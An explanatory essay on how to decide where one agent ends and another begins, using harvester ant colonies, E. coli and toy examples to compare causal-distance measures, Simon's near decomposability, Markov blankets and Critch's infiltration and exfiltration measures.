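# How to decide where one agent ends and another begins: boundaries and causal distance

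## The question, and what must be fixed before it can be answered

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can explain well by saying that it chooses actions for their effects. People and other animals are the usual examples, but biologists also use the word for single cells, economists for firms, and computer scientists for some programs and robots. Anyone who calls something an agent has to say what belongs to it and what belongs to its surroundings. Physics helps little here, because the same laws hold on both sides of a skin, a cell membrane or a factory fence. Researchers in several fields have therefore proposed tests for where one agent ends and the next begins. Some test for a boundary, meaning a layer through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. Others measure causal distance, meaning how little or how indirectly a change in one system can affect another,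 however far apart they are.

Many disagreements about the results start before anyone runs a test, because people count different things as agents. An ant colony is a good example.

### Counting the agents in an ant colony

Red harvester ants (*Pogonomyrmex barbatus*) live in the desert grassland of the American southwest and eat seeds. A colony has a single queen and usually lasts 20 to 30 years, but its workers live only about a year. Foragers lose water in the sun, so on a dry day the colony has to give up either water or food. Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, followed 93 colonies for at least two summers each between 2016 and 2021. In most of the years they were observed, 35 colonies cut their foraging by at least a fifth on the driest days. Another 22 rarely or never did. Colonies kept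 these habits from year to year, even after the workers that first showed them had died.

A forager ant can find out how dry the day is only by going outside, because humidity inside the nest stays constant. When she returns, she puts down her seed in the entrance chamber. Without orders from any other ant, she stays in or leaves again depending on how often she meets other foragers coming home with food, and apparently also on how much water she lost on earlier trips.

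There are good grounds for counting such a nest as one agent, and also for counting each ant as an agent. The question "how many agents?" combines four other questions.

If we ask what is separate, each ant counts as one unit, because she has her own body and goes back to her own patch of ground to search.

*What is unified?* There is a strong case that the colony is, because each forager that returns with a seed changes the odds that another will leave. This feedback is better evidence of unity than the ants' similarity. Foragers from one colony do stop at the same level of dryness, but thermostats with the same setting in separate houses would also switch on together without being part of one heating system.

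*What acts for ends?* A forager goes out for seeds, which looks like an end of her own. The workers are sterile, though, so reproduction has to be an end of something larger. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work which found that colonies that foraged less on dry days produced more offspring colonies. Restraint is therefore useful to the colony, but this does not yet show that the colony chooses restraint because it is useful.

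*What stays the same over time?* The ants and the colony both persist over a week, but only the colony and its queen do over five years.

The answers also differ in simpler cases. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), require an agent to be an individual, to be the active source of what it does, and to act according to some norm of its own. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement follows no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the active source of the warming. Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, wants biologists to count organisms, units of evolution and agents separately. If metabolism defines an organism, she argues, then the single honey bee is the organism, while the hive is both the unit of evolution and the main agent.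 Sameness over time also needs its own criterion. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, treats picking out an agent at one moment and recognising it again later as different abilities.

### Variables, graphs and bits

A *variable* is anything that can take different values, such as the humidity at noon or the position of one ant. A *candidate* is a set of variables that someone proposes as one agent before applying any test. A boundary for the candidate divides the world into the *interior*, the *boundary* itself, and the *environment*, which is everything else.

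Researchers often skip identifying the agent, because in their models they already know which part they built as the agent. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures, explicitly treats the agent as a predefined set of nodes and leaves for later the problem of finding which nodes in a larger collection make up the agent.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of Mr Jones, who turns his sprinkler on or leaves it off. This affects how green his grass is, so an arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass. An equation for each arrow or group of arrows specifies how the later variable responds to the earlier ones.

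An *intervention* sets a variable directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, to see what else changes. Suppose Mr Jones and his neighbour run their sprinklers on the same evenings because both decide by looking at the sky. An observer would find the two sprinklers closely correlated. But if the observer turned on Mr Jones's sprinkler, his grass would get greener and the neighbour's sprinkler would stay off.

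The lawn also illustrates the definition of an agent. Mr Jones waters the grass because watering makes it green. If the grass stopped needing water, he would probably stop watering it, but a timer on the same sprinkler would keep running.

*Conditional mutual information* takes some arithmetic. It is the number of bits that one variable tells about another to someone who already knows a third. The starting point is entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

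H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a coin to introduce its search for biological individuals. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Let X be the result of a fair coin toss that only a lookout can see. She calls out a result, Y, which is right nine times in ten. Her call reduces the listener's uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between X and Y.

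Now a messenger who has heard only the lookout carries her report further, and he garbles one report in ten. His message, Z, is correct 82 per cent of the time, and by itself it is worth 0.32 bits about the coin. To a person who has already heard the lookout it is worth nothing, since everything the messenger knows about the coin came through her. The formula is

I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Y, Z)

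and here it gives 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. Replace the messenger with a second lookout, who sees the coin for herself and is equally reliable, and the result changes to 0.47 − 0.26 = 0.21 bits. She has a view of the coin that does not pass through the first lookout.

Most tests of a boundary use this difference. If the boundary is complete, the environment affects the interior only through it, just as the coin affects the messenger only through the first lookout. A value above zero means that the environment also affects the interior by another route.

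Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself show which variable affects which. Two variables that are independent can also become dependent once a third is known. If someone tosses two fair coins and records only whether they match, the record alone gives no information about the first coin, but it gives one full bit once the second coin is known. Anyone who checks variables only in pairs will miss this dependence.

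### Purpose, variables and time step

These measures apply to recorded variables rather than to the world directly, so someone first has to decide what the boundary is for, which variables to record and how often to record them.

The four common purposes for drawing a boundary around an agent are prediction, responsibility, protection and design. Someone predicting will put the boundary wherever it gives good forecasts for little effort. For example, knowing an ant colony and its past activity helps most in forecasting how busy its trails will be on a dry morning, but forecasting which ant will leave next requires following individual ants.

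Judging responsibility requires knowing which agent each action belongs to. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) presents a formal model in which a function assigns each action variable to an agent. Whoever builds the model supplies that function, and so sets the boundaries between agents before blame is judged.

When the purpose is protection, boundaries should be drawn more generously, because leaving out something that matters is usually the worse mistake. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) discusses programs that learn from rewards, and concedes that it may be impossible to say which lines of a short program are the agent and which are its environment. It suggests picking out an agent anyway, while allowing that the larger program may matter in its own right. Such overlapping boundaries do no harm when deciding what to protect, though they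 would complicate counting votes.

A designer wants to separate the parts she can adjust from the parts she has to take as given. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from N. Jiang in which a learning program processes its observations with a neural network. The designer may count the whole network and the random number generator as the agent, or only the network's last few layers. Her choice can change which behaviour counts as optimal.

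Abel and colleagues argue from cases like this that any measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame" with four parts: a boundary, a set of causal variables, a criterion for what counts as pursuing a goal, and a standard for which changes of behaviour count as adaptation. They call the choice of each part arbitrary and leave open how to choose well. "Arbitrary" seems too strong once someone has stated a purpose, since for most purposes some frames are plainly worse than others. Whether a boundary that depends on a frame is a real feature of the world is a separate dispute.

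Whether something counts as an agent can depend on which variables the model includes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he does in a model that includes his legs, because he can still walk around the garden.

Grain, which is how finely the variables divide the world, has a similar effect. Gordon and colleagues measured foraging by counting the ants that crossed an imaginary line in 30 seconds. Such counts can show that one colony differs from another, but they could never show that a single ant is an agent, because no variable in the data belongs to a single ant. (For that the researchers relied on a different study, with individually marked foragers.)

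A coarse grain can also hide the dependence between a candidate agent's parts. Suppose exactly one of two foraging ants is outside at any moment, and a fair coin toss decides which each time. A record of only the number of ants outside is always "one", so it carries 0 bits of information and can't reveal that the ants' locations are related. Recording each ant separately shows that either ant's location determines the other's, which is 1 bit of mutual information.

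The finest grain is not necessarily the best. Nobody could collect data on a colony molecule by molecule, and there is also a theoretical objection. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) analyses a simulated creature that has to categorise falling blocks, and uses the result to dispute the common view that only the smallest parts of a system have causal power.

The time step is the interval between successive readings of the variables. Krakauer and colleagues warn that over very short or very long intervals, the regularities that mark out an individual are unlikely to show up. They also doubt that anyone can know the right variables and time scale in advance, so they propose trying many divisions of the data and keeping the ones that score well. This makes the early choices less binding, but the search is still limited to the measurements someone chose to take.

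### One bacterium, from a millisecond to a month

The effect of the time step is easiest to see in a single cell. The candidate here is one *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, including everything inside its outer membrane.

With a step of one millisecond, very little happens in a bacterium between readings. An average protein takes about 10 milliseconds to cross the cell, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities. The distance a protein diffuses grows with the square root of the time, so in one millisecond it gets about a third of the way. A protein at one end has had no time to affect the other end, and the cell does not yet behave as one thing. Almost any lump of matter would also pass a test for persistence at this step. The concentrations in a bacterium predict its concentrations a millisecond later very well, but the same is true of the drop of water next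 to it.

The cell is a much better candidate for an agent when the time step is a few seconds. That is long enough for its proteins to cross it hundreds of times. The cell can also respond to a change in food concentration by changing how it rotates its flagella, the filaments it swims with, and Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium that does this as a full agent. But its metabolites, the small molecules that its chemistry uses and produces, are already being replaced, with a turnover time on the order of seconds according to BioNumbers. A candidate defined as a list of particular molecules has therefore begun to lose members, while one defined by a pattern of concentrations, a membrane and a way of swimming is still intact.

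In a rich medium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so one cell at the first reading may be eight at the next, an hour later. Most of the old proteins survive and pass to the daughter cells. Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Global protein turnover quantification in Escherichia coli reveals cytoplasmic recycling*, measured the turnover of about 3,200 of the bacterium's proteins. They could confirm active breakdown for only 15 per cent of the proteins in cells that were short of carbon and doubled every six hours, and for 43 per cent in cells short of nitrogen. In the carbon-limited cells, most of the other proteins were diluted as the cells grew and divided.

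A population that doubles every six hours doubles 120 times in a month. Suppose the first cell had about four million protein molecules and none ever broke down. After 22 doublings, or five and a half days, its descendants would carry an average of one of those molecules each. By the end of the month, almost none would carry any. A lineage with inherited traits continues from one monthly reading to the next, so a researcher working on a timescale of months will find that lineage, while one working on a timescale of seconds will find a swimming cell.

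The answer depends on the conditions as much as on the length of time. A starving bacterium stops dividing, so if it survives the month, there may still be only one cell. Even then, it may not be made of the same matter. Gupta and colleagues found that cells without nitrogen slowly break down many of the proteins in their cytoplasm, the fluid inside the cell, probably to reuse the amino acids.

It is reasonable to match the time step to how long the candidate agent takes to sense something, act on it and be affected by the result. A swimming bacterium does this in seconds. A harvester ant colony adjusts its foraging from one day to the next, so a researcher studying its response to drought would do better with steps of a day.

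### The order of the tests

Someone who has a candidate in mind can then proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the purpose, the variables and the time step.** This rules out candidates that the data could never reveal, such as single ants in a count of traffic.
2. **Measure causal distance.** This rules out candidates whose parts cannot affect one another, or can do so only too weakly or too late to matter.
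3. **Test whether the boundary screens the inside from the outside.** This rules out boundaries with another way through; researchers call a boundary that passes a Markov blanket.
4. **Measure how far the candidate determines its own next state.** This rules out candidates that mostly follow their surroundings.
5. **Intervene.** This rules out ties that exist only as correlations, like the one between the two sprinklers.
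6. **Check that the interior chooses actions for their effects.** This rules out things with a good boundary and no agency, such as a rock.

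## Measuring causal distance

The parts of an agent must be able to affect one another, and they usually do so more strongly or quickly than outside things affect them. Outside things are at a greater causal distance, which often comes from physical distance but can also come from a wall, a password or a cell membrane.

In *Agent membranes and causal distance*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Lakin (2024) applies the idea to agents. A person who lives a thousand miles from everyone else is hard to shoot. A bacterium usually can't get far enough away from whatever might harm it, so it relies on its membrane. The membrane controls much of what goes in and out through ion channels and other openings, which helps the bacterium take in energy and keep out toxins. In Lakin's view, an agent that fails to maintain causal distance dies.

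His other example is a computer on which each process has permission to read or change only the resources it needs. Two programs can then run on the same chip without having access to each other's files. Encryption can enforce the permissions, and the system is secure to the extent that it verifies what it receives and signs what it sends.

Lakin doesn't propose a measure of causal distance. He proposes only that infiltration, meaning information that enters without passing through the boundary's proper side, would show that something had pierced a membrane. This could reveal a leak, but not how far apart two systems are when nothing leaks. The obvious candidates for measuring that distance are the number of steps in a causal graph, the delay between cause and effect, the strength of the effect, and the number of bits that get through a chain of intermediaries.

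### Steps and delays

The easiest way to measure causal distance is to count the arrows on the shortest path from one variable to another. Mr Jones's sprinkler is one step from his grass. But the count depends on which variables the graph includes. If we add variables for the water in the air and the moisture in the soil, the grass is three steps away, although nothing in the garden has changed. The count also ignores how reliable each step is, and ten reliable steps may transmit more influence than one unreliable step. The only result that doesn't depend on how the graph is drawn is the absence of any path. If no chain of arrows leads from one part of a candidate agent to another, the first part cannot affect the second.

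Delay, the time between a change and its first effect, does not have this problem, because the total time stays the same however finely someone divides the path. It also fits the bacterium, whose two ends are too far apart to affect each other within a millisecond. But a late effect can be strong and an early one weak. A solicitor's letter may take three days to arrive and then change the recipient's life, while the gravity of a passing lorry reaches her almost at once and has no noticeable effect.

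### Strength: cutting the wire

To measure strength, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat each arrow as a wire and ask what changes when someone cuts it. The open end still needs an input, so they feed it random values. These occur as often as the real source would produce them, but they have no connection with what the source is doing at the time. The strength of a set of arrows S is

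C(S) = D(P ‖ P_S)

Here P is the joint distribution of all the variables before the cut, and P_S is the distribution after it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how far one distribution departs from another. If X is the only direct cause of Y, the strength of the arrow from X to Y is their mutual information.

Simpler measures go wrong in ordinary cases. Suppose a landing light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. If a coin toss sets the upstairs switch, the light is on half the time whether the downstairs switch is up or down, so the downstairs switch has an average effect of zero. Yet every flip of that switch changes the light. Measuring its influence by cutting the wire gives the right answer, 1 bit.

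Transfer entropy, a common measure for time series, is how much information, in bits, one system's past provides about another's next state beyond what the other's own past provides. Janzing and colleagues test it on two devices that repeatedly copy each other's last state, with occasional errors. At an error rate of 10 per cent, their formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.21 bits and a causal strength of 0.53 bits. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the causal strength rises to 0.92 bits but the transfer entropy drops to 0.06 bits, because each device's own past now predicts its next state almost perfectly. Anyone relying on transfer entropy would therefore conclude that the devices had become causally more distant, even though their coupling had strengthened.

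The cutting method has its own weaknesses, such as missing redundant connections. Suppose a sender puts the same fair bit on three wires and the receiver takes the majority value. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, so each has a strength of 0 bits, but all three together have a strength of 1 bit. A researcher who tested the wires one at a time would think that the sender had no effect on the receiver.

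The result also depends on how often the source varies. A fire alarm that goes off on one day in a thousand and always empties the building has a strength of about 0.011 bits a day, because on nearly every day nothing happens. Its *channel capacity*, the most that the same arrow could carry under any pattern of inputs, is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as measuring factual influence and capacity as measuring potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from data. For protection, capacity is probably the better measure, since a wall may be there to stop an attack that has not yet happened.

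### Bits that survive a chain

Influence often travels through intermediaries. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z cannot tell more about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. Anyone who has Y could produce Z from it, perhaps with some added randomness, without looking at X again. Amplifying, averaging or recoding Y can therefore make its information about X easier to use, but cannot add to that information.

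A relay shows how quickly information is lost. Someone sends a fair bit along a row of links, each of which flips it with probability 0.1. After two links, the bit is wrong if exactly one of them flipped it, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. After three links, the probability of error is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.244. For n links that each flip the bit with probability p, it is ½(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ). Deriving this formula is an exercise in a problem set from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. The information that survives is 1 bit minus the entropy of the error.

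| Links | Probability that the bit is wrong | Bits that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 |

The plain data-processing inequality only rules out a gain in information. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys sharper versions that guarantee a loss. A link that flips a bit with probability δ passes on at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information that reaches it. For δ = 0.1 that limit is 64 per cent. The relay stays within it, passing on 60 per cent at one link (0.531 to 0.320) and 62 per cent at the next (0.320 to 0.198).

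Real systems usually have several routes between two points, and Polyanskiy and Wu extend the limit to whole networks. They delete intermediate and receiving variables at random, keeping each with a probability equal to the largest share of information it can pass on. The chance that some path from source to receiver stays open is an upper limit on the share that gets through. For one relay of three links, the limit is 0.64³, or 26 per cent. With two separate relays carrying the same bit, the limit rises to 46 per cent, and the information that arrives rises from 0.198 to 0.347 bits. The second route brings the ends causally closer, though the shortest path still has three steps.

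The number of surviving bits is a better measure of causal distance than the number of steps, because adding a perfectly reliable intermediary to the graph adds a step but doesn't change the number of bits. However, surviving bits are measured using mutual information, which two variables can share without one affecting the other. The researcher therefore still has to know that the source affects the receiver, or set the source's value directly.

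*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) considers very long chains, like the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Information about the original message can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. Near that limit, each further step can lose hardly any information. Whatever survives a very long chain must therefore pass through the later steps almost perfectly, and everything else is lost. In a closed box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the details of where each molecule was, but information about the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume survives because these quantities stay the same.

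Some information about the original can survive even when every step adds noise. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then throws the first away. They cut two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. After many rounds no single string is reliable, but the number of strings doubles each round and their errors partly cancel. The average length of a very late generation is still about as good a guide to the original length as one string cut directly from the first piece.

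A reviewer, in a comment published with the post, calls the mathematics close to tautological because information cannot keep falling for ever. The reviewer also objects that the theorem gives no general way to find the quantities that survive. Both points seem fair. The theorem is also limited as a tool for drawing boundaries, because it concerns endless chains and we can infer little from it about a membrane only a few steps thick. After three links the relay still delivers a fifth of a bit, which could easily matter.

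### Weak influence and controlled influence

All of these measures track how much influence gets through, but none distinguishes an agent that influences can barely reach from one that selects which influences to let in. Lakin's bacterium is meant to be the second kind, because he describes causal distance as an agent's ability to control how it and its environment affect each other.

Suppose a cell meets 100 particles of food and 100 of poison. A thick, uniform wall lets in each particle with probability 0.1, so the cell gets about 10 of each. A selective membrane lets in 95 per cent of the food and 5 per cent of the poison. The cell with the membrane therefore takes in about half as much poison and more than nine times as much food.

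Measured in bits, however, the cell with the membrane is the less distant of the two. An observer who looks inside after each encounter and sees food, poison or nothing new learns on average 0.10 bits about what was outside the walled cell, and 0.86 bits about what was outside the cell with the membrane. The better-protected cell depends more on its surroundings because its response varies with what they contain.

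Causal distance should be measured separately for each kind of influence. A cell's membrane puts the cell further from poison and closer to food, and a single number for the cell's distance from its environment would hide both facts. Similarly, a well-designed computer system might let a program read a file but not change it, which makes the distance short for influence from the file to the program and long for influence in the other direction.

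Selectivity alone doesn't show control. A tea strainer holds back leaves and lets water through, but its holes stay the same whatever it contains. The case for control is stronger if the openings respond to the state of the interior, for instance if a cell takes up less of a nutrient when it already has plenty.

### Why distance alone draws no line

Even a perfect measure of distance wouldn't settle how close two things must be to belong to the same agent. In the relay, call the sender A and the next three stations B, C and D. If any two that share at least 0.3 bits belong to the same agent, then A and C belong together (0.320 bits), and so do B and D, but A and D do not (0.198 bits), so closeness doesn't sort the stations into groups. A different threshold gives different pairs, and there is no reason in the relay to prefer one threshold over another.

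Wentworth ran into a related difficulty when he applied his idea to agents in 2022. Anyone can draw a boundary around a rock and claim that the rock is optimising its own behaviour. He proposed looking for systems that steer things *far* from themselves, with many layers of variables in between, as a person does when making arrangements now for a party next month. Only a small summary of what the agent does reaches the distant target, so details such as the air molecules bouncing off the planner's hair don't matter. The summary stays much the same if someone moves the boundary outwards by a few layers, say from a driver's skin to the body of the car. Wentworth counted this flexibility as an advantage, but it means that influence at a distance can help to show that there is an agent somewhere without showing exactly where it ends.

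### Comparing the coupling inside with the coupling outside

One way to avoid the threshold is to compare connections with one another. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room is nearly even after several hours, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

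Simon writes the system as a table of numbers. The entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. It is large for neighbouring cubicles in one room, small for cubicles on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If the table lists each room's cubicles together, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε.

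Suppose two rooms are each divided by a partition into two cubicles. The cubicles in one room start at 30 and 20 degrees, and those in the other start at 12 and 10. The rooms exchange heat only through the wall between the 20-degree and 12-degree cubicles. For each degree of difference between two neighboring cubicles, the temperature of each changes by 1 degree an hour if a partition separates them, and by 0.01 degrees an hour if the wall does. After three hours, the cubicles in each room are within a tenth of a degree of each other, but the rooms are still about 13.6 degrees apart. The gap between the rooms takes ten days to shrink to 1.3 degrees.

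In any nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends on them only in aggregate. This is why one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the temperature evens out across the building. Delay and strength, which were separate measures above, are connected here because the effects of weak links take longest to show.

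Someone still has to choose ε, but the choice matters less when there is a wide gap between strong and weak links. Simon applies the method to chemistry, where covalent bonds typically have an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10. In a glass of pure water, thresholds of 20 and 70 would pick out the same molecules. The relay has no such gap because its links all have the same strength, so there is no natural place to draw a boundary.

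The method does not work for every system. Simon points out that very few of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable, although he thinks that many of those in nature are. In his picture of the economy, consumers belong in no single block because they have strong links to most industries. He also admits that hierarchy may seem common partly because complex systems without it would be too hard for us to understand, so we might largely fail to notice them.

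Weak coupling can also determine what a system does. A drone's sensors and motors may exchange thousands of signals a second while its pilot sends a few commands a minute. Comparing signal rates would put the pilot outside the system, which may be correct, but it would also understate her influence, because she decides where the drone goes.

The method identifies rooms as readily as it identifies agents. For harvester ants, it gives different candidates at different time steps. Over one second, what happens inside an ant hardly depends on her nestmates. Over an hour, a forager does depend on them, but mainly through how often she meets one carrying food, which is the kind of aggregate dependence Simon describes. The single ant is therefore a reasonable candidate at the shorter time step and the colony at the longer one, but each still needs a test of whether its boundary screens the inside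 from the outside.

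## Testing whether a boundary screens the inside from the outside

As in the example of the coin and the lookouts, the test is whether the environment tells anything more about the interior once the boundary is known. For a complete boundary it doesn't:

I(interior; environment | boundary) = 0

A set of variables with this property is a *Markov blanket*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea for Bayesian networks, which are graphs like the one of Mr Jones's garden with a probability rule for each variable. He wanted to know which other variables matter when working out the value of a given one. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) lists them as the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

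Suppose Mr Jones looks at the sky before he decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. The sky also affects whether it rains, the sprinkler and the rain both wet the grass, and wet grass muddies a neighbour's shoes. The sprinkler's blanket consists of the sky, the grass and the rain. Rain is included even though it doesn't affect the sprinkler, because if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on. The shoes are outside the blanket because they are a clue about the sprinkler only for someone who can't see the grass.

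A boundary can pass this test trivially if it is too large. If an ant's boundary includes everything in the world except the ant, no environment is left outside it, so the test can't fail. Researchers therefore look for a small boundary, ideally the smallest one that passes.

The test takes only simple arithmetic when all the variables follow a joint bell curve. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) shows that a blanket then amounts to zeros in the precision matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of variables is related once all the others are known. If the interior correlates with the boundary at 0.8, and the boundary correlates with the environment at 0.5, the boundary is a blanket only if the interior and the environment correlate at exactly 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If a researcher measures 0.6 instead, a correlation of 0.38 remains after she controls for the boundary, so something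 else must link the inside and the outside.

### Friston's blankets, and two meanings of the word

In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston applied Markov blankets to living things as part of his *free energy principle*, which holds that anything with a lasting blanket will look as if it were forming beliefs about its surroundings and acting on them. He divided the boundary into sensory and active states. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) defines sensory states as those that affect the interior but aren't affected by it, and active states as those that affect the environment but aren't affected by it. In *E. coli*, the sensory side would include the receptors that bind food molecules, and the active side the flagella.

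Friston expected blankets to be common because most forces act only over short distances, so two distant things can affect each other only through whatever lies between them. But Biehl, Pollock and Kanai noticed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) that he and his colleagues had used "blanket" for two different conditions.

The 2013 version restricts which variables may appear in the equation for each part's rate of change. The environment may not appear in the equations for the interior and the active side, and the interior may not appear in those for the environment and the sensory side. Later papers instead require the interior and the environment to be statistically independent at any one moment, given the boundary's state at that moment, once the system has settled into its usual pattern. Biehl and his co-authors proved with counterexamples that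 a system can satisfy either condition without the other.

A correctly wired boundary can fail the snapshot test. In a toy example, the environment is the weather, which is fair or foul with equal probability and changes so rarely that it is nearly always the same at two successive readings. A sensor takes a fresh reading at every step and is wrong one time in ten. The interior stores the sensor's previous reading and receives nothing except through the sensor. But the stored and current readings are separate readings of what is nearly always the same weather, so the interior provides 0.21 bits of information about the weather beyond what the sensor's current state provides. The snapshot test therefore falsely indicates a gap in the boundary.

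A snapshot can also miss a real gap in the boundary. Suppose somebody tosses a fresh coin outside at every step, and the interior sometimes copies the result directly, bypassing the sensor. By the time the copy is in place, there is a new coin outside, and its result is independent of the one copied. The snapshot therefore finds no dependence between inside and outside.

Biehl and colleagues found a further problem with the labels. Some later papers assume both the wiring condition and a second condition, which removes certain circulating flows between the parts. Together, these assumptions leave a chain from the environment to the sensory side, then the active side, then the interior, with no direct link from the sensory side to the interior. An animal built like this would have eyes connected to its brain only through its muscles. Most of the critique targets Friston's larger claim about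 beliefs, and Biehl and colleagues say their results don't rule out the general idea.

Blankets may also be uncommon. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined weakly coupled linear systems with random noise. They found that even in these simple systems, blankets don't arise in general and need sparse connections. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel accepted that the derivations he discussed were largely correct, but denied that they were fatal to the free energy principle. He conjectured that the principle would survive if its defenders stated it in terms of whole histories rather than momentary states.

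Beck and Ramstead also define the blanket over histories. The history of the interior is independent of the history of the environment, given the history of the boundary. They concede that snapshot blankets are rare even in systems with the right wiring. Using histories fixes the toy case, because the sensor's full record determines what the interior has stored. This definition seems better for agents, since almost any agent has some memory and would fail the snapshot test for that reason alone. However, it needs far more data, because a sensor with two states has only two possible snapshots but 1,024 possible histories over ten steps.

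### A test on dividing spots

Most arguments about blankets concern equations chosen because they are easy to solve. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tried the snapshot test on a more lifelike system, the Gray–Scott model of two chemicals that spread and react on a flat surface. With suitable settings, one chemical gathers into round spots that feed on the other. The spots grow, stretch and split in two, and those in crowded places die.

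Pearson simulated the spots and collected about 96,000 observations of single spots. He defined the interior as the average concentration at a spot's core and the exterior as the average in a ring just outside its edge. For the boundary he used the net flow of each chemical across the edge, which seems a natural choice because the spots persist by exchanging chemicals with their surroundings.

Before Pearson took the boundary into account, the inside and the outside shared 0.11 bits of information. When he conditioned on the flow, this rose to 0.19 bits. His explanation is that the flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so both sides help to cause it. If the flow is known, a higher concentration inside implies a higher one outside, just as someone who knows that two coins match can infer one from the other. When he conditioned on the concentrations at the edge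 instead, the shared information fell to 0.09 bits, so most of the original dependence remained.

A thicker boundary did screen the inside of the spot from the outside. With a band about as wide as the spot's radius, the interior and the region beyond the band shared less than 0.01 bits, given the flow and a summary of the band. However, Pearson then drew circles of the same size in the gaps between spots, and a slightly thinner band screened those too. The good screening was therefore mostly a result of how chemicals spread, rather than of anything particular to the spots.

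The result also depended on Pearson's choice of statistic. A test based on ordinary correlations suggested that the flow removed nearly 40 per cent of the shared variation, so a researcher who ran only this test would have reported a partial blanket.

These results count against thin boundaries more than against blankets in general. Pearson reduced the inside and the outside to averages, which by the data-processing inequality can hide dependence but not create it. But he also reduced the boundary to two numbers, and a fuller description of it, or a record of its history, might have screened better. Either way, the empty circles show that a region can pass the test without containing anything a biologist would want to count.

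### Critch's definition

Andrew Critch's 2022 LessWrong post *«Boundaries», Part 3a* avoids some of these difficulties by describing how one moment leads to the next. He defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else. The boundary has an active side and a sensory side. Together, the boundary and the interior carry out a decision-making process that keeps this arrangement going.

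He starts with W_t, the state of the whole world at time t, and assumes that it depends on the past only through the previous state. He then divides W_t into four parts, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice. The parts don't have to be separate regions of space. The table lists them, using a bacterium as an example, and shows which parts may directly affect each one's next state if the boundary is perfect.

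| Part | Symbol | In a bacterium | May depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior ("viscera") | V | DNA, proteins inside the cell | V, A, P |
| Active side | A | flagella | V, A, P |
| Sensory side ("passive") | P | receptors | A, P, E |
| Environment | E | water, food, other cells | A, P, E |

Real boundaries are never perfect, so Critch measures how far each one falls short. *Infiltration* is the information that the environment gives about the next state of the interior and active side, beyond what the system's own present state already gives:

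Infil = Agg_t I( (V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

*Exfiltration* is the same thing in the other direction:

Exfil = Agg_t I( (P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}) ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t )

"Agg" stands for any way of combining the values from different time steps, such as their average or their maximum. The choice matters when failures are rare. A boundary that lets in one bit at one step in every thousand has an average infiltration of 0.001 bits and a maximum of 1 bit. The average would be enough for forecasting an animal's behaviour, but a prison guard would want the maximum.

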